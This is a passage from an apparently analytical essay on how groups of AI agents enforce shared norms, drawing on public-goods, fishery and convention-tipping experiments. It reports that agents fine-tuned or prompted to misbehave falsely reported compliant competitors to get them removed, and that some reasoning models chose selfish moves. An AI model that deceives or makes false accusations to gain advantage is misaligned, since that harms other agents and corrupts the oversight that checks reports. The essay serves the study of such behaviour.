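Those reasons describe the difference but don't establish that reasoning caused it, since the models differ in many other ways. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 12.6 at the high setting, although the high setting had only one run. In Rehm's harshest fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, in every case because the group removed members. It is safer to conclude that some early reasoning models were good at finding the selfish move in the contribution game.

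The cooperative groups seldom punished anyone, so their high contributions don't show that they would defend the norm against a newcomer that contributed nothing. Defending it would also be difficult because the game relabels the agents every round, so they can't keep track of a repeat offender.

### When members can report one another

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt tested groups in which half the agents were unwilling to follow the norms because they had been fine-tuned or prompted to behave badly. They used three competitive settings: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and a shared fishery. Every agent had the rules in its prompt, so none had to infer them. Any agent could report another, and the penalty was removal, which meant earning nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Each setting had eight runs.

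In the simplest version, a single report removed an agent. With fine-tuned offenders, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in two of the three settings, because the offenders falsely reported their competitors. The offenders reported more accurately in the fishery, where other agents' overfishing hurt them too. This suggests that reports of silly-rule violations would be less trustworthy, since a self-interested agent gains nothing from stopping a harmless offence.

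Enforcement was more accurate when a separate model checked the reports, and it usually improved further when the system also used each reporter's record. No version was best in every setting. The most consistent version wrongly removed about half as many compliant agents as the simplest one when both caught the same share of violators.

Ye and Steinhardt measured whether the right agents were removed, not how far violations fell. Removing violators should make violations rarer, but it is unclear whether the threat of removal also made the remaining agents behave better. The threat deters violations only if complying makes an agent less likely to be removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent loses 100 points if removed and gains 20 from a violation. If the group removes 60% of violators and 10% of compliant agents, a violation adds 50 points to the agent's expected loss, which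 outweighs the gain. If the group removes 60% of violators and 50% of compliant agents, a violation adds only 10 points to the expected loss, so the agent does better by breaking the rule.

### What decides whether the norm holds

The experiments differ in too many ways for a ranking, but between them they vary most of the conditions that matter.

| Experiment | Members opposed to the rule | What the others could do | Could opponents adapt? | Result |
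|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 1 of 5 | Talk | Yes | Fishery survived, pasture and pollution collapsed |
| Ashery and colleagues | 2% to 67% needed to win | Nothing | No | Convention flipped above a threshold |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None placed in the group | Pay 1 token to take 3 | – | Contributions depended on the model |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Half | Report at no charge, leading to removal | Yes, until removed | Checking reports protected compliant members |

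Whether newcomers adapt to the group can matter more than how many arrive. In the example with 100 agents, 15 committed M-users convert everyone. If 15 newcomers arrive using M but follow the same two-out-of-three rule as the residents, the number of M-users falls from 15 to 6, then 1, then none. Even 40 such newcomers would adopt the residents' convention.

Residents also learn, so a newcomer that does well by breaking the norm can lead them to abandon it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents copy the strategies of peers with higher payoffs and can punish one another. An unpunished overfisher earns more than its neighbours, so agents that copy higher earners will overfish too. Punishment can prevent this by lowering the overfisher's payoff.

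Sanctions can also raise the tipping point, at least in theory. With the payoffs Ashery and colleagues used, an agent does best to follow the majority of its partners. Suppose that Q-users also take 200 points from every M-user they meet. Using M then gives a higher expected score only if more than 70% of partners use it, so an agent that judges from three partners should use M only if all three did. The tipping point rises from 11 committed agents to 67. This assumes that everyone still using Q punishes, however many points they lose by doing so, and that the agents weigh the penalties sensibly.

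A group that can punish may still fail to do so. In Melting Pot, two unrestrained visitors among 16 players were enough to ruin the harvest for the residents, who probably had no practice at shooting offenders. Groups that regularly punish breaches of silly rules would at least get that practice, and would show newcomers early that they enforce their rules.

### Agents trained from scratch

The thresholds for language models probably don't carry over to agents that learn everything by reinforcement. Those thresholds depend on the habits of particular models, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes them partly to biases from pretraining that grow as agents interact. An agent trained from scratch lacks these biases but will have others, such as a tendency towards whatever is easiest to learn. It also can't understand an argument about overfishing. More generally, *Mobility,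 Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that language models still behave inconsistently in social simulations.

The problem of false reports comes from incentives, so it is more likely to carry over to Allelopathic Harvest, where agents have much the same incentive to shoot innocent rivals.

Tipping can carry over only if the residents keep learning. A visitor with a frozen policy resembles a committed agent, unless it was trained to respond to the residents. But in Melting Pot's tests the residents are frozen too, so visitors can influence them only within an episode. The outcome could be quite different in a group of CNM agents whose classifiers kept learning, because the newcomers' shots would enter the public record alongside the residents'.

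Suppose n red-planting newcomers join a green group to make 16 agents, and every agent has equally many chances to shoot each of the others. Newcomers take 20% of their chances to shoot green planters, residents take 10% of their chances to shoot red planters, and no agent shoots its own side. Agents then take 0.2n/15 of all chances to shoot green planters and 0.1(16 − n)/15 of all chances to shoot red planters. The classifiers label whichever colour is punished more as forbidden, so green becomes forbidden once n reaches six. If residents take only 5% of their chances, four newcomers are enough, the same number that visits the green planters in Melting Pot.
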